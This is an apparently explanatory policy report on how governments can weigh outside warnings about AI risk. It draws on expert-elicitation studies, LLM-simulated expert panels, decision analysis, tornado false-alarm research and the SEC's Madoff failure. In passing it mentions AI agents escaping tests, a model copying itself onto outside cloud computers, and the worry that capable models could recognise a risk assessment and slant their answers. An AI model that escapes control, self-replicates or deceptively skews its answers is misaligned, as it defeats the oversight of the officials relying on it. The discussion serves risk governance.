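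Cooke helped invent the method he was testing, though he and a colleague had released the data from 45 earlier studies for others to check. The decision analyst Robert Clemen checked 14 of them, leaving out one question at a time, and found that performance weighting did better in nine, which could easily be chance. A later, much larger analysis of the older data found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of comparisons. All these tests use questions with known answers, but researchers can rarely check the answers that clients paid for.

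The World Health Organization used the classical model to estimate the global burden of foodborne disease, drawing on 72 experts in 134 overlapping panels. Willy Aspinall and colleagues (2016) found that weighting the experts equally made the panels' answers acceptably accurate but vague. Weighting experts by performance made the answers more informative while keeping them accurate.

Trend models sometimes forecast better than expert panels. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies with past forecasts from experts and from simple models that extended earlier cost trends. The models did better overall, but both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology, so averaging more forecasts wouldn't have helped.

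### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 people from 37 countries for three online Delphi rounds between September and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, a safety organisation or a think tank, or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. Policy documents and widely read preprints counted as research, and nobody needed a degree.

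Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual and again assuming that companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic precautions |
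|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With precautions, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The panel thought that users and the public were most exposed, but that developers of general-purpose AI and governments were most responsible for acting.

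"Catastrophe" here included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy, so the 21.5% can't be compared with forecasts of human extinction. An official also shouldn't combine the 18 risks. If each had an independent 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely, but Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't ask about this combined probability and that the risks are probably correlated.

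The percentages are means, so a very worried minority could have raised them, much as the dissenter raises the mean from 1% to 4.9%. Panellists did disagree most about the likelihood of catastrophic harm. The researchers showed the distribution of points for each risk and made the data public, so readers can check whether a minority raised the means. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and that the panellists had no record of accurate forecasts.

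### From test scores to estimates of harm

AI companies mostly test what a model can do, and officials can't tell from those results how much harm to expect. Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI tried to connect capability to harm for cyberattacks. They divide the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

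Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI lets each group make 15 attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage is $22.5 million a year.

To link those numbers to a model's abilities, Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine that a particular hacking exercise is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve. The experts then estimate the probability that a criminal group with that AI could write a certain kind of malware. They repeat this for about five exercises of increasing difficulty, so analysts can use a new model's test results to look up an estimate without consulting the experts again.

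A computer combines the estimates by drawing many random cases. For each case it picks one expert and uses only that person's estimates, which keeps the disagreement in the final result. A lone dissenter on a panel of ten would determine about a tenth of the cases.

The researchers checked their starting figures by sending a security expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but only one expert was tested, and spotting three planted errors doesn't show that the other nine figures were right. Each risk model also takes experts up to a month of part-time work. The researchers say the method probably underestimates risks from rare but enormous losses, and they don't claim it works for bias or lost jobs.

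### Language models as panellists

Few people understand both AI and a specialty such as ransomware, so Murray and colleagues also asked a language model to play five cybersecurity experts. Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea further in work first released in February 2026, using five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded. In each panel, the model played five characters, including a malware engineer and a compliance officer, as well as the facilitator.

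In one test, the panels predicted how well an AI agent had done on a set of hacking tasks, given the scores of other agents. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for averaging the other agents' scores. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and tasks, most of this skill disappeared. The models evidently relied on what they knew about familiar systems, which would help much less with a danger nobody has seen before.

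The study also compared the models with people. In an earlier study by Murray's group, two human panels had estimated how much AI would help malware writers, and their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one panel. Its estimates were therefore plausible for a human panel, but the two panels disagreed too much to show whether those estimates were accurate.

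Simulated experts weren't very different from one another when the same model played them. On a set of ransomware questions, their answers differed by 2.4 points in the opening round and by only 0.5 after they had seen the summary of each other's reasons. Answers from the same character played by different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five characters on one model are therefore closer to one person's opinion than to five. An official who uses such a panel should run it on models from several companies and treat the first-round spread as the better sign of uncertainty.

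The exercise has the advantage of being easy to repeat. One question was about the ransom paid by victims who pay, normally about $550,000. Four of the five characters on each panel started instead from the average across all victims, including the 70% who pay nothing. Lorenz and Fritz noticed this in the models' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. With human experts, they would have had to reconvene the panel.

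*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom doubted that simulated experts could replace people. The paper raises a problem of circularity, since the systems estimating the danger are built in much the same way as the systems being assessed. More capable models might also recognise a risk assessment and slant their answers. Nobody has shown that the estimates are accurate in absolute terms, and ministers may not accept them even if they are. Participants still wanted researchers to keep testing the idea, because suitable people are hard to find.

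Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several risk models on different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but point to the same precaution as the most helpful, and an official can often act on that shared result.

### Who gets onto the panel

An outsider's chance to influence these AI estimates depends first on the entry rule.

| Study | Who could take part | A benefits adviser | A self-taught writer on AI risk |
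|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | People with two years in a relevant AI job or three research contributions | Probably excluded | Admitted, if the writing was substantial enough or the writer worked at a safety organisation |
| Murray and colleagues | People with expertise in both AI and the particular danger | Excluded | Probably excluded from a panel on hacking |
| Lorenz and Fritz | Characters invented by the researchers | Present only as an imitation | Present only as an imitation |

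The rule Saeri and colleagues used is fairly open to people without credentials, but it favours people who already work on AI risk. An economist who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to write three papers about it. Kurt Gaudette, the industrial security specialist who testified to the Senate, might not have qualified either. An imitation of a benefits adviser can repeat what advisers have published, but not what a real adviser learned from last week's claimants.

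No pooling rule can restore a view that the organisers left out. Suppose one in ten qualified people would put the chance of a disaster at 40%. A panel of ten picked at random would have a 35% chance of including none of them. That chance is probably higher if panellists recommend their colleagues, which was one of the four ways Saeri et al. found people. If the WHO had run a Delphi study with only hospital infection specialists in March 2020, the panel would probably have agreed that Covid wasn't airborne, even if their answers were anonymous.

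In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) consider the choice of experts crucial to any forecast about AI. They recommend mixing disciplines and asking people only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines still lack. They also argue that members of the public have relevant knowledge as users and often quickly learn enough about the subject to contribute.

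Officials should check for overlap between studies as well. Four of the workshop paper's eleven authors, including Murray, are also contributing authors on the Delphi study, so the two aren't fully independent.

### Test questions for unprecedented risks

The classical model would let an outsider who got onto the panel earn influence, but it needs good test questions. These are easy to find for a benefits system. The organisers can ask how many refusals a tribunal overturned last year, or how long the average appeal took, and an adviser who has sat through hundreds of appeals may well do better than a professor.

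Nobody has permanently lost control of AI, so there are no past cases to test experts on. Organisers could use related questions instead, such as how many companies will report by June that an agent escaped from a test. But people who answer those accurately may not be good at judging the larger danger. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to long-term risk estimates, so weighting participants by their accuracy would probably have changed the combined estimate very little.

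It is also possible that nobody has the skill the test is meant to find. Colson and Cooke cite a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on how people behave, and the course of AI depends on the behaviour of companies, governments and attackers. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a risk model without checking it against outcomes, but that the purpose of the model is to avoid waiting for those outcomes. If an office can't write fair test questions, it can give everyone equal weight, publish every answer with its reasons, and state plainly that nobody has tested how well these people judge this kind of risk.

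## Choosing a method and deciding how much to do

Red teams, forecasting tournaments and structured expert elicitation are useful for different questions, so an official should choose among them based on what is still unknown about the warning.

| | Red team | Forecasting tournament | Structured elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question it answers** | Can this fail, and how? | Will a stated event happen by a stated date? | What do informed people believe about something nobody can score yet? |
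| **Time and cost** | Hours for one safeguard, weeks for a whole plan, plus access to the system and its records | Weeks and thousands of dollars for a team of superforecasters, then months or years until the scores | Three to four months for three Delphi rounds, with some experts charging hundreds of dollars an hour |
| **Minority view** | One person can prove the point by making the system fail | Organisers score it in the end, but a median hides it until then | Depends on the pooling rule and on who is invited |
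| **Record** | Often finds real faults, though Team B exaggerated Soviet strength | Pooled forecasts usually beat individuals but have underestimated AI | Weighting people by test scores usually helps on questions with known answers; nobody knows how well it works on unprecedented risks |
| **Typical failure** | Officials take a clean result as proof of safety, or ignore a bad one | Organisers ask what is easy to score, or all the forecasters miss the same thing | Organisers choose a panel that already agrees |

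A red team gives an outsider whom most experts reject the best chance to make their case. A security tester can show that a system is vulnerable by breaking into it, whether or not other experts agree, whereas a lone dissenter on a panel may have little effect on the median judgment.

### Which method to use first

If the warning is about a fault in a system already in use, officials should check some cases by hand and then bring in a red team. Suppose a claimants' group says that a program is miscalculating benefits. If 5% of its decisions are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a few caseworkers could check 60 files in a week. The red team can then work out what triggers the mistakes. A tournament would add little, because caseworkers can find out from the files whether the group is right. A Delphi panel would take longer than checking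 the files, and the program would keep underpaying people in the meantime.

The office should start with the tournament when someone expects a capability within two years, because the tournament's questions take time to resolve. Dario Amodei's warning about agents seizing parts of the internet is one example. While the questions are open, a red team can test current models and give the forecasters its results. Neither method shows how much damage the capability would do, so the office also needs a panel to estimate that.

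For a catastrophe without precedent, governments should start with expert elicitation, mainly to learn how far apart the experts are and why. A red team can then challenge the assumptions behind a company's claim that it will stay in control of its AI. Forecasting tournament questions about early signs are also worth asking, but the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise with sceptics and worried experts suggests that the answers won't settle the disagreement.

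An office may do all this and still have no probability that it trusts. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking what the government would need to be able to do in a crisis, however likely that crisis is. For example, officials can work out today who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone could legally order the cloud company to shut the model down.

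Mengesha and colleagues collected scenarios for four dangers: loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. They then rated how useful various government capabilities would be in each. Mobilising the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. But they judged that mobilising institutions would stop the crisis outright in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model already in use. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so the ranking is weak evidence. The cloud question is still worth asking a ministry, because if nobody there can answer it, the ministry has found a gap without having to forecast anything.

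### Three warnings and a $50 million decision

Every number in this example is invented. A health ministry uses an AI agent to run hospital bookings. Officials think there is a 5% chance that an attacker will take control of it and cause $1 billion in losses. A manual back-up would cost $50 million and halve the losses, saving $500 million if the attack happens. The back-up is worth buying only if the chance of an attack is above 10% (50/500), so the ministry should not buy it at the officials' estimate of 5%.

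Three outsiders then warn the ministry: a security engineer, a journalist and a former employee of the supplier. Each is twice as likely to speak up if the hazard is real as if it isn't, so each warning has a likelihood ratio of 2. To update their estimate, officials convert 5% to odds of 1 to 19 and multiply by the ratio.

If the three reached their conclusions independently, officials multiply by 2 three times:

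1/19 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8/19, which is a probability of 8/27, or about 30%

If all three are repeating one argument, officials multiply by 2 once:

1/19 × 2 = 2/19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%

| | Three independent warnings | One argument repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the attack | 30% | 9.5% |
| Expected saving from the back-up | $148 million | $48 million |
| Cost of the back-up | $50 million | $50 million |
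| Net result | $98 million gain | $2 million loss |

The three people warning the ministry, the hazard and the back-up are the same in both cases. Whether the ministry should spend the money depends on whether the warnings are independent.

The case for buying the back-up is much more secure than the case against. If officials had started from 5.3% instead of 5%, even one repeated argument would have been enough to reach 10%. The three warnings need a combined likelihood ratio of only about 2.1 to justify the back-up, so the journalist would need only a little evidence that the engineer lacked. Three independent warnings with a ratio of 1.3 each would also be enough, because together they would raise the probability to 10.4%. Officials should therefore ask each person what they saw for themselves and what they heard from the others.

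They should also ask how many people could have noticed the problem but said nothing. Suppose such a person would speak up 20% of the time if the hazard is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. Each person's silence then has a likelihood ratio of 80/90, or 0.89. If ten people could have noticed and three independently spoke up, the probability is about 16%, compared with 30% if the other seven are ignored. If 20 could have noticed, it is about 5%, close to the ministry's starting estimate. Silence counts for less if the others have signed confidentiality agreements or are afraid of losing their jobs.

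### When waiting helps

The ministry could also test the system before deciding. Suppose a red team would take six months and cost $2 million. It has an 80% chance of finding the weakness if the hazard is real, and a 10% chance of reporting one if it isn't. The ministry would buy the back-up only if the red team reported a weakness.

| Choice | Three independent warnings | One argument repeated |
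|---|---|---|
| Buy the back-up now | $98 million gain | $2 million loss |
| Test first, with no chance of an attack in the meantime | $101 million gain | $28 million gain |
| Test first, with a 10% chance that a coming attack arrives in the meantime | about $90 million gain | about $24 million gain |

If the outsiders are repeating one argument, the ministry should test first in either case. Without a test, it would turn down the back-up, and the test could show that this would be a mistake. With three independent warnings, the ministry is already fairly sure that it should buy the back-up, so testing first is worth only $3 million more than buying at once. That advantage disappears if a coming attack has more than about a 3% chance of arriving during the six months.

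Waiting also has to produce information. If a ministry postpones the decision for six months without commissioning a test, it only leaves the hospitals exposed for longer.

### When nobody can undo the harm

The example has so far treated the $1 billion loss as money the government could eventually replace. If patients would die, officials might reasonably count the loss as $3 billion. The back-up is then worth buying at any probability above 3.3%, so the ministry should have bought it at 5%, before anyone warned it. Waiting also looks worse. With one repeated argument and a 10% chance that a coming attack arrives during the test, buying now and testing first both come out at about $93 million.

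Measures can also be hard to undo. If the ministry closes the booking project and the engineers leave for other jobs, it can't easily restart the project if the warning proves false. Officials should generally prefer a measure they can undo, even if it costs a little more.

A precaution against human extinction has to reduce the chance that it happens, since it makes little sense to talk of halving the loss. Officials could not correct a mistake afterward, which is a strong reason to act before the evidence is complete, but they still need some reason to think the precaution works.

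### When nobody trusts the probability

Experts may disagree so much that an official can say only that the probability is between 1% and 40%. The back-up is worth buying only if the probability is above 10%, so this range doesn't settle whether to buy it. But suppose better record-keeping would cost $4 million and halve the $1 billion loss. It would be worth the money at any probability above 0.8%, so the ministry could adopt it without deciding which expert was right.

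An article in Lawfare recommends a stronger rule for AI, known as maximin, under which governments choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The article argues that if regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, governments shouldn't wait to adopt it until they can easily measure the costs and benefits.

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made most sense under three conditions: nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people have little to gain by taking the risk. Warnings that AI will escape human control arguably meet the first two. Whether they meet the third depends on how much a precaution would make people give up. A company loses little by keeping records of what its AI agents do, but a ban on advanced AI could deprive the world of new medicines and a great deal of wealth. Maximin therefore justifies record-keeping much better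 than it justifies a ban.

It also works poorly for a government that faces many possible catastrophes. If the government spends whatever it takes on the first, it may have nothing left for the others, or for a less dramatic harm that is 90% likely.

### Six steps, from monitoring to restriction

A graded response lets officials match the measure to the evidence.

| Step | What the government does | Evidence that justifies it |
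|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Gives a named official a list of signs to look for | A mechanism that critics have not refuted |
| Fund research | Pays for an audit, a red team or an expert panel | An open question whose answer could change a decision |
| Demand information | Orders a company to hand over records and test results | Good reason to think that the company has facts outsiders need |
| Require tests | Makes developers pass a test before release | A demonstrated failure in this system or a similar one |
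| Commit in advance | Names a sign, an action and the person who must take it | A harm that could move faster than a new law, and a sign that outsiders can measure |
| Restrict | Limits, suspends or bans the system | Harm already happening, or an expected loss greater than the full cost of the restriction, with no milder step that would work |

The lowest steps need very little evidence if the possible harm is large. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price was criticising a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as "fearmongering".

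One of Price's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA management's target was no more than one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The managers could have waited for warmer weather without settling that disagreement.

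Price also suggests that people should accept a risk from species-threatening AI no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million. That may be a good ambition, but no panel or tournament can tell a risk of one in 10 million from one in 10,000, so anyone who had to prove that AI was this safe would fail even if it was. Price's principle is a good reason to look into a warning, but officials need more than that before they restrict anything.

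Requiring companies to disclose information can reduce a risk without a ban, especially if the government publishes the information. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, discuss an American rule that, from 2006, made food companies state the amount of trans fat on their labels. Once customers can compare products, a safer one may win sales from its rivals. In their hypothetical example, a company with no competitors would sell 15% more by making its product safe enough to avoid a warning, while one with competitors might sell 40% more. AI companies might respond in the same way to published test results if their customers care about the risk, but customers may care very little about harm to other people.

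Advance commitments are useful because officials can argue about which warning sign should trigger action before anyone is under pressure. For example, a government might commit to suspending a model within 48 hours if an independent tester finds that it can copy itself to outside computers. Some AI companies have made such commitments voluntarily. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the companies have set quite different thresholds, that nobody can reliably confirm when a company has crossed one, and that competition tends to undermine voluntary restraint. A government making its own commitment therefore needs to have a tester, a named official and the legal power to act in place beforehand.

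Officials don't have to take the steps in order. When people first complained about Robodebt, the Australian government could have stopped collecting the disputed debts that week. That would have been a restriction on its own program, and the government could have collected any genuine debts later. Forcing a company to withdraw a product that millions of people use needs much stronger evidence. Even then, the government can make the restriction lapse after six months unless somebody shows it is still needed.

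### Could a tiny probability justify anything?

In a 2009 story by Nick Bostrom, which Russell (2022) continues in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger approaches the philosopher Blaise Pascal in a dark alley. The stranger claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life for his wallet. Pascal is almost sure the stranger is lying, but he multiplies the enormous reward by the tiny chance that the offer is real, and hands over the wallet.

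A ministry that relied on expected losses could fall for the same trick. Suppose a caller says that some experiment has a one in a trillion chance of killing all eight billion people alive. If the ministry values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $80,000. Without offering new evidence, the caller then adds that the experiment would also prevent the birth of 100 billion billion future people, and the expected loss rises to $1 quadrillion.

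Philosophers haven't found a rule that avoids this problem without creating another. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, people should give up something certain, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something vastly better. Under a timid theory, they may pass up an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under the remaining theories, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

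Officials can allow for mistakes in their own calculations, as a friend advises Pascal to do in Russell's story. An official who calculates a probability of one in a trillion is far more likely than that to have made a mistake, so the figure can't support a large budget. Hiller and Hasan argue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* that people can also discount a tiny chance if there are many others like it. For every caller who says that an experiment might destroy the world, another could say with as little evidence that stopping it might.

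These replies don't work against a warning with a probability of 1% or 5%. The entry *Pascal's mugging* on the Effective Altruism Forum criticizes the way people sometimes use the label for any case with high stakes, however likely the harm is. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over 78 years, is about one in 20,000 a year. Airlines and nuclear regulators spend a lot on smaller risks than that. The superforecasters' estimate could be badly wrong, but they didn't reach it by naming an ever larger number of victims.

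Some governments ignore risks below a fixed probability. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that it rates below one in 100,000 a year, or that are more than two years away, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The superforecasters' figure is about five times that minimum, but the two-year limit would probably exclude the risk anyway. A minimum is practical because officials can't study everything. They should still check what they have left out, because 100 unrelated hazards that are each just below the minimum add up to a risk of about one in 1,000 a year.

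### Precaution has risks of its own

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the best-known version of this objection. He argues that a strong rule against creating risks "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A hospital that delays an AI system for reading scans avoids the system's mistakes but keeps making mistakes the system would have caught. A rule against any step that might cause harm would forbid both using the system and delaying it.

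Sunstein thinks the rule seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some risks. They dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so harm from a new technology bothers them more than the benefits they miss without it. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. An official who has just read about rogue agents may not think of the patient whose scan a tired doctor misread.

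He is right about the strong form of the principle, but he accepts that it can make sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of disaster. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, contains a more modest version. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A measure that does more harm than good isn't cost-effective, so the modest version doesn't lead to paralysis.

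To answer Sunstein's objection, officials have to count the harm a precaution does as part of its cost. If the manual back-up for hospital bookings would cause $30 million worth of missed appointments, its total cost is $80 million, and it is worth buying only if the risk is above 16%. The ministry should still buy it if it has three independent warnings, but the case against buying is now much clearer if the warnings all repeat one argument.

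Even a public warning can do harm. Robinson and colleagues group the people who hear one by whether they would be better off stopping the activity it warns about and whether they do stop. The warning helps people who should stop and do, but it harms those who stop needlessly, such as someone who gives up all fish after hearing about mercury in some kinds. It may also make people anxious without changing what they do.

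Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people use an AI system for health advice, which harms 10,000 of them and helps the other 90,000. After a public warning, half of those harmed stop using the system, and each avoids $100 of harm, for a total benefit of $500,000. One in ten of those helped also stop, and each loses $40 of benefit, for a total loss of $360,000. The warning produces a net benefit of $140,000. But if one in seven of those helped had stopped, the loss would have been about $514,000, and the ministry would have done better not to issue the warning. A warning that specifies which questions the system gets wrong would probably frighten off fewer of the people the system helps.

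### Do false alarms wear out public trust?

Officials often worry that if they act on a warning and nothing happens, nobody will listen the next time. The best evidence on this comes from American tornado warnings, because there are many of them and about three in four are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared places with different false-alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries were 14% to 32% higher. The study didn't observe whether people took shelter, so its evidence about behaviour is indirect.

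For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 residents of 17 counties about what they had done, within weeks of a tornado or a warning. The odds that a resident took any protective action were about 18% lower for each additional ten percentage points in the county's false-alarm rate. Yet residents hardly noticed the false alarms. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most of these areas. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the results, partly because only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

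A larger study, Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found no such effect among about 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States. Respondents guessed on average that 39% of tornado warnings were false, while the real figure for their counties was nearly 90%. The real rate didn't predict whether people had taken protective action, and those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. But for about 30% of respondents, every warning in their county over five years had been false. With rates so high nearly everywhere, the survey may not have included enough places with reliable warnings to show a difference.

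False alarms therefore probably do some damage, but people don't stop listening altogether. In Lim and colleagues' survey, 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, though people don't always do what they say they will.

The reason for a false alarm may matter as much as the number of false alarms. Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, lies below a dam whose siren sounded eight false alarms in four years. The first came when a crew working on the system set it off by accident. Nautilus reports that whenever the siren sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found nobody else there. A forecaster who issues a tornado warning for a dangerous storm that produces no tornado has made a more forgivable mistake. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning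 that didn't come true, and 35% described one issued without good cause.

Officials can explain why they acted, what they didn't know and what they learned afterwards. This openness can reduce scepticism, according to *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023). Officials can also start with steps that require nothing from the public. If a ministry funds a red team and it finds no fault, few people will think the government raised a false alarm.

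Waiting for stronger evidence before issuing any warning is a risky way to protect trust. The National Weather Service notes that if it arbitrarily issued fewer warnings, more tornadoes would strike without one. Simmons and Sutter calculated that the service couldn't reduce casualties by trading more missed tornadoes for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

Missed alarms damage trust too. Nautilus describes an online experiment in which people received seasonal forecasts and could pay for protection against extreme weather. Compared with people who received more accurate forecasts, those who got frequent false alarms spent less on protection, while those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more. The latter group spent more even when the forecast predicted a normal season, because they had stopped believing it. A minister who wrongly tells the public that an AI system is safe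 should expect people to disbelieve the next reassurance.

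## Setting up a channel for outside warnings

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found Harry Markopolos's formulas hard to follow, but the agency also mishandled his warnings about Bernard Madoff in ways that had nothing to do with mathematics. Its inspector general, David Kotz, documented these mistakes in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009). His team searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people, and their findings are a good guide to what an AI ministry should avoid.

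### How the SEC lost the Madoff warnings

Kotz summarised the findings for senators in September 2009, in testimony printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010). He counted six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. One was from Markopolos, who sent versions in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005, the last of which listed about 30 warning signs. Markopolos thought it "highly likely" that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and thought front running, or trading ahead of customers' orders, was an unlikely explanation.

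The SEC's Boston office understood the complaint and wanted an investigation. But the agency was worried about offices hoarding cases, so Boston passed this one to New York, where Madoff worked. The head of the Boston office emailed the head of the New York office, and a couple of weeks later Boston checked that someone had the case. Kotz thought that if Boston had kept the case, its staff would probably have uncovered the fraud.

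The enforcement staff in New York were relatively inexperienced and didn't see how important Markopolos's analysis was. They discounted him because he wasn't an insider and had mentioned a reward. The reward was a poor reason to doubt him, since he could have claimed one only for front running, the explanation he thought unlikely. They turned down his offers of more evidence and spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser.

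The staff had at least two chances to check whether Madoff was trading. He claimed to buy and sell options in enormous volumes, so other organisations should have had records of the trades. The staff asked the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an industry regulator, about one date, learned that Madoff had held no options that day, and did not follow up. They also drafted a letter to the European firms he supposedly traded with, but decided not to send it. Kotz agreed with the committee's chairman that one phone call or letter would have exposed the fraud.

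A different part of the SEC had also come close to catching Madoff. In 2004 and 2005, two offices examined him at the same time, and one team learned about the other from Madoff himself. One team drafted a request to the NASD for trading data but never sent it, because reading the data would take too long. In the other office, an assistant director heard from a financial institution that Madoff's account had shown no activity, but didn't tell the examiners.

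The SEC never considered the complaints about Madoff together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had started with a 1% chance that he was a fraud, and that each complaint was three times as likely if he was one than if he wasn't. One complaint would raise the chance to about 3%, but six independent ones would raise it to 88%. The real complaints weren't fully independent, because several relied on the same suspiciously steady returns, but they came from people as different as a hedge fund manager and an anonymous informant.

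The failed examinations also did harm. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and some were reassured because it had found no fraud.

Kotz was studying a known failure, so his findings can't show how many equally convincing complaints were false. This hardly matters, because the check required only a phone call. Even if only one such complaint in 1,000 were true, the call would be worth making to catch a fraud that senators put at $50 billion.

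### A procedure for receiving warnings

Kotz was considering recommendations that would suit an AI ministry well. He wanted the SEC to record where each tip came from, why staff did or didn't act on it, and who decided. He also wanted deadlines, interviews with the sources of credible tips, and a review by someone who knew the subject before anyone rejected a tip. A ministry could turn these into six steps:

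1. Log every warning when it arrives, and search for earlier ones about the same system.
2. Sort it by what it claims and how urgent it is. Urgency depends on how soon the harm could happen and whether anyone could undo it.
3. Assign it to someone who can test the claim and demand records, and who doesn't work on the project. An office that passes a warning on keeps the file open until the new office accepts it in writing.
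4. Reply by a fixed date with reasons, including what the office did not test, so that nobody can use the reply as proof of safety.
5. Publish the claim, the test and the result, leaving out private details and anything that would help an attacker.
6. Write down what would reopen the file, and name someone to watch for it.

Suppose a pharmacist warns a health ministry that an AI prescribing assistant mistakes pounds for kilograms. A child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms) would get 2.2 times the right dose.

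| Entry in the log | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant misreads weights entered in pounds |
| Urgency | Same day, because a child could get a dangerous dose |
| Assigned to | A hospital pharmacist who had no part in buying the system |
| Chance that the claim is true | 40% before testing, 3% after |
| Test | 50 invented patients, with weights in both units |
| Result and reply | All 50 doses were correct. The ministry replied after two days and said that it had tested only the current version |
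| Reopen if | The supplier changes how the assistant handles weights, or any hospital reports a dose at least twice the correct one |

Within 30 days of receiving a warning about human extinction, a ministry can tell the sender which step of the argument it will test, who will test it, and when it will write again, even though it can't determine by then whether the warning is correct.

The procedure also needs regular checks. Kotz's office made 21 recommendations about enforcement, and the SEC's enforcement director promised to implement them, according to HousingWire's *OIG Uncovers SEC Enforcement Issues in Securities Fraud*. More than eleven years later, the inspector general's office said in an audit that the SEC could "further strengthen" its handling of tips, according to the SEC's *Audit, Evaluation, and Other Reports*.

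### Why false alarms belong in the log

The office should keep the entry even though the pharmacist was wrong, because a missed warning looks the same as a false alarm until someone discovers the harm. Deleting the SEC's dismissed complaints in 2007, for example, would have removed the ones about Madoff.

A full log, unlike a record of successes alone, also lets an office estimate how many true warnings it dismisses. Suppose it dismisses 400 warnings in a year, then picks 40 of them at random and tests them thoroughly. If two prove true, the best estimate is that about 20 of the 400 were true, though with a sample this small the real number could plausibly be from about 2 to 68.

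Staff can reuse the work too. If a second hospital reports the same fault a year later, staff can repeat the 50 tests in an afternoon. Because the log includes the probabilities they gave, they can also check their calibration.

Offices should log reassurances the same way they log warnings. If a supplier writes that its AI agent can't stop a payment without approval, someone can test that claim, and the office will want the letter if the agent later stops a payment without approval.

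### Who can use the existing channels

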